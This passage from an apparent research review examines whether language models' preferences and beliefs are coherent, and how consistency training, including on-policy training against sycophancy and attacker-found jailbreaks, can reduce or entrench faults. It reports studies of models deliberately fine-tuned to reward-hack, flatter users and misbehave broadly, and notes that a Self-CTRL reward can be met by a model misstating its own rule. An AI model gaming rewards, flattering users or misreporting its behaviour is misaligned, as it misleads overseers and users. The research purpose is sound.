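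But the conclusion is too strong. If a body of text came from one author who always chose according to the same ranking, a perfect next-word predictor of that text would reproduce the author's choices, so its preferences would be transitive. Cycles must come from something other than next-word prediction itself, such as disagreement in the text, imperfect learning, or prompts unlike anything in the text.

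Disagreement in the training text is enough to produce cyclic preferences. Suppose the authors split evenly between the three rankings of a Condorcet cycle, ABC, BCA and CAB. If a user asks about each pair in a separate conversation, a perfect predictor gives A over B, B over C and C over A a probability of two thirds each. Its answers form a cycle every time if it always gives the most likely answer, and a third of the time if it samples. Its answers never form a cycle within one conversation. Once it has answered A over B and B over C, only the authors with the ranking ABC fit, so it predicts A over C. A trader could therefore exploit this model only across conversations. Chawla and colleagues make the related point that a preference measured by pooling conversations can look stable while individual conversations differ.

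Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves a similar result for beliefs in a setting where half of the writers assert a claim, half deny it, and writing style hints at which. If those who assert it wrote 70% of the text in one style and 30% in another, an exact predictor gives the claim a probability of 70% or 30% depending on the style of the question. A trader can sell the model a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 70 cents in the first style, buy the same bet back for 30 cents in the second, and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data would not help, since the predictor is already exact.

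Dragonevskiy accepts that style in the training text is evidence about its author, and that the predictor is right to use it there, but argues that a user's choice of wording is no evidence about the claim. This argument holds only when a change in wording leaves the question the same.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* proves that the standard rule for turning a model's internal scores into word probabilities is equivalent to maximising utility plus random noise. Because the equivalence holds within one prompt and the utilities can differ in the next, the proof is a less direct answer to Goldstein than it appears. It also applies to a model that, when asked about each pair in a separate prompt, chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 90% of the time.

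*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that variable choices are not irrational in themselves, so random variation in a model's answers doesn't support the argument either.

The test results do not point to next-word prediction as the cause. Base models, whose only training is to predict text, should be the worst offenders if Goldstein is right. Yet none of the clear violations that Song and colleagues found came from a base version of Llama. (The GLM-4.5 base model did very badly on Ajayi and colleagues' test, but that test can count trivial dips as failures.)

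A philosophical reply is that base models have no preferences that could be intransitive. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that they are generally neither rational nor irrational, because the only norm that applies to their internal states is to learn the training data. Even so, a base model trading someone's money could lose it to a money pump if its choices were intransitive, whether or not it had preferences.

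Goldstein's argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one Goldstein draws. Next-word prediction does not require transitivity, and training on text by people who disagree makes it less likely, so a developer who wants transitive choices has to get them from some other part of training.

### Training a model to follow one utility function

One option is to train the model on choices that already fit a ranking. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes an experiment of this kind with Llama-3.1-8B and choices between two investments. Each investment has a value V, equal to its expected return minus β times a measure of risk. Training minimises the average of

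(log-odds that the model picks A − κ·(V(A) − V(B)))²

where κ sets how decisive the choices should be. The target log-odds are differences of a single score, so a model that matched them everywhere would be perfectly transitive. The researchers trained one version with β close to zero and another with a higher β, then tested both on investments absent from the training data:

| Measure (1 is perfect) | Before | Nearly risk-neutral | More risk-averse |
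|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Equal treatment of identical options | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Stable odds when a clearly worse option is added | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

The model learned the intended attitudes to risk well. The values of β estimated from its choices on new questions were 13% below one target and 1% above the other. Transitivity was already close to its maximum before training, and it fell slightly in the more risk-averse version. The new questions had the same form as the training questions, so the experiment does not show whether the model would apply the same utility function to, say, an insurance policy described in ordinary prose.

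Evidence of transfer from other methods is similarly limited. REPAIR reduced cycles on new examples of the same task, and DReST changed choices between gambles that were not in its training prompts.

### A coherence penalty tested on untrained patterns

The fullest test of transfer involves beliefs. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a two-part penalty. The first part is the profit a trader could lock in against the model's stated probabilities. If the model gives 80% to a claim and 60% to its negation, a trader can sell it a $1 bet on each for a total of $1.40 and pay out exactly $1, for a profit of 20 cents per bet. The second part applies when the model gives the same claim different probabilities in two question formats.

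The first version of the training failed in two of the four runs. The model became coherent by giving probabilities that no longer tracked the truth, and its accuracy on questions that required chaining two facts fell to chance. Some of the failed models gave every claim 50%, which passes any test on negations because a claim and its negation then add up to 100%. Others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

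Dragonevskiy then added a term that rewards accurate probabilities on claims whose truth is known. The table gives averages over ten runs, all on claims that the model had not seen in training:

| Measure | Before training | Trained on facts only | With penalty and accuracy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit per bet from negations (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit per bet from two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
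| Profit per bet from chains of comparisons | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

The third row is the most relevant here because the penalty never covered chains such as "X is higher than Y, Y is higher than Z, so X is higher than Z". Training on facts alone made the model less coherent on these chains, but adding the penalty made it more coherent than it was before training. In the first experiment, however, coherence on claims joined by "and", which the penalty also did not cover, was no better than before training.

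Part of the improvement on negations comes from the accuracy term, which cut the profit from 0.282 to 0.118 without the penalty. The accuracy term had no such effect on the two formats, so the improvement there comes from the penalty. With a larger model of 7 billion parameters, one run in four still collapsed, scoring 51% on facts. The larger model was also nearly certain of most answers even before training, so a low profit is weak evidence that its probabilities were sensible.

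Transitivity of "higher than" is also an easier case than transitivity of preference. Mountains have a true order by height, and the accuracy term can keep the model's answers close to it. A developer who penalises preference cycles usually has no correct order to train against.

### A loss for beliefs that drift

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a different kind of coherence. They ask a model the same multiple-choice question several times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Its own answers give it no new information, so its probabilities should not shift on average, which statisticians call the martingale property. In practice, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

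Kim and colleagues' loss trains a model's average prediction for an early answer to match its average prediction for a later one. They prove that a low loss limits the drift between the two, including on new questions from the same distribution, provided that the model is flexible enough and the estimates are good. In experiments that go beyond this guarantee, two models trained on one commonsense benchmark also drifted much less on two other benchmarks, one of science questions and one of mixed academic subjects. All three benchmarks use multiple choice, so the experiments tested transfer to new content but not to a new format.

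Less drift did not always mean better probabilities. Kim and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The table compares Llama-3.1-8B before and after training, with five sample answers in the prompt each time:

| Benchmark | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
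| Commonsense (used in training) | 0.197 | 0.067 | 78.0% | 77.0% |
| Science | 0.126 | 0.085 | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| Academic subjects | 0.128 | 0.157 | 61.2% | 62.2% |

Calibration improved most on the benchmark that supplied the training questions and got worse on the academic subjects. A model's belief can be wrong without drifting, so the loss does not directly correct such errors.

### Stored answers and fresh answers

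Consistency training can also fail to transfer because the model learns the wording of its examples. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of prompts that differ only in something the model should ignore, such as a user's remark that the answer is C.

The usual offline method records the model's response to the clean prompt and trains the model to give that response to the altered prompt. The recorded responses stay fixed throughout training. In the on-policy method, the model writes its own response to the altered prompt at every step, and a frozen copy that sees the clean prompt scores each token (a word or part of a word). Training minimises the sum of

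ln P(token | altered prompt, current model) − ln P(token | clean prompt, frozen copy)

averaged over the model's own responses. This corrects the mistakes that the model is making now, which may be absent from a set of stored examples.

On new questions, the average rate at which three models adopted a user's wrong answer was 15.4% without training, 11.2% with the offline method and 8.1% with the on-policy method. Han and colleagues conclude that offline training tends to memorise surface forms. Their best evidence is on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request. Against a fixed set of new jailbreaks, both methods stopped nearly every attack. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacker against each model. The on-policy models still resisted about 99% of attacks, while the offline models did worse. (The abstract gives the offline figure as 87%, but the results section implies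 95%.)

Offline training on jailbreaks also reduced one model's accuracy to single digits on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. Memorisation alone would not explain a drop this large, so the offline models may have other problems.

The difference between the two jailbreak tests suggests that fixed test sets may overstate how consistent a model's preferences are. Researchers have tested REPAIR, ELSPR and most other methods in this field only on fixed test sets. A test with an attacker trained to find three options that a model ranks in a cycle would be much harder to pass, and closer to what a money pump requires.

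### Consistency can entrench a fault

Training a model to match the majority of its own samples favours its more common answer, whether or not that answer is good. Suppose a model gives one answer 70% of the time, and a developer trains it to match the majority of three samples. If training succeeds, the rate rises to 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78%, and a second round raises it to 88%. An answer that starts at 30% falls to 22% and then 12%.

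This training can even strengthen a preference cycle. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A 70% of the time each, its three answers form a cycle, violating transitivity, in 37% of trials. After two rounds of training, the model answers each question more consistently, but the share of trials with a cycle rises to 68%.

A penalty on the cycle itself avoids this, but it too tends to preserve what the model already favours. Suppose the three rates are 90%, 90% and 60%. A penalty on the chance of a cycle pushes the log-odds of the 60% preference about four times as hard as those of either 90% preference. Training is therefore most likely to reverse the weakest preference, even if it is the only one the developer would have endorsed.

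Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested such effects on 108 models with known faults. They made these by fine-tuning open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In five, the model generates its own training examples, for instance by choosing the response it is most confident in or by revising a draft. The other two train the model to treat a clean prompt and an altered version of it alike, in either its answers or its internal activations.

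| Fault | Runs in which it decreased, all methods | Average change, matching answers | Average change, matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misconduct learned from narrow bad examples) | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Spurious correlation (relying on an accidental pattern) | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
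| Sycophancy (confirming a user's wrong answer) | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes brittle faults and reinforces stable ones. The sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while the reward-hacking responses varied widely. A small and a large model's responses to the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

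As a control, Africa and Mani also trained each model on a single response it had generated for each prompt, without selecting responses or testing them for agreement. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment fell in 80%, so much of the apparent benefit of consistency may come from further training on the model's own text. Sycophancy did not rise in the control, which suggests that selecting or refining the responses makes it worse.

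The increase in sycophancy also occurred mainly in base models. It averaged 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1, while the instruction-trained versions barely changed. This helps reconcile the result with those of Han and colleagues and *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), where similar training reduced sycophancy. Those experiments started from ordinary models that usually answer a clean prompt well. Africa and Mani started from models that were already sycophantic, so the answers copied from the clean prompts were often sycophantic too.

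### Whether coherent answers guide action

A model's stated choices might have no influence on what it does, even if they satisfied every axiom on new options. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They had seven language models choose between outcomes in four areas, such as which policy to enact or which country's people to save, and fitted a utility ranking to each model's choices in each area. On average, the rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

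They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In half of the prompts, this outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other half from the bottom third. Three other models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promised outcomes. If the ranked preferences motivated the models, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have been better.

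| Comparison | How often the first kind of entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urgent appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The second shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could detect it. Zhou and Ackerman's choice of tasks with room for improvement also mattered. According to the forum post *do llms have desires*, the same appeal for effort had no effect on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding.

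The models could have these preferences and still show this result. They may not have believed in the sponsor, or they may have wanted to win in both conditions, since saving lives in a less favoured country is still a good outcome. But their work was no better for preferred outcomes than for no outcome at all, which counts against the second explanation. Their work got worse when the promised outcome was harmful, so they did not simply ignore the promise, though safety training might produce that reaction without any ranking of outcomes.

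Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted the advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Preferences may therefore carry over more readily to other decisions between options than to the quality of work. If so, a consistency penalty on forced choices would be most likely to work in systems that recommend or select.

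In medical decisions, the choice itself is the action. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely each possible diagnosis is and what it would decide, then find the weights on different errors that best explain its decisions. For example, if a model recommends treatment whenever the chance of disease exceeds 20%, it acts as if missing a case were four times as bad as treating a healthy patient, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If it also says that a missed case is ten times as bad, it should recommend treatment whenever the chance exceeds about 9%.

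In four areas of diagnosis, many models made decisions coherent enough for such costs to describe them to some extent. But the models had significant difficulty reporting those costs accurately and adopting different ones on request. A developer who tests only a model's stated priorities could approve trade-offs that the model does not apply to patients.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes training on this gap directly, with a reward that is high when the model's stated rule correctly predicts its behaviour. The model can earn the reward by changing either its behaviour or the rule. For example, if it says it refuses a certain kind of request but complies, it can start refusing or stop saying that it refuses.
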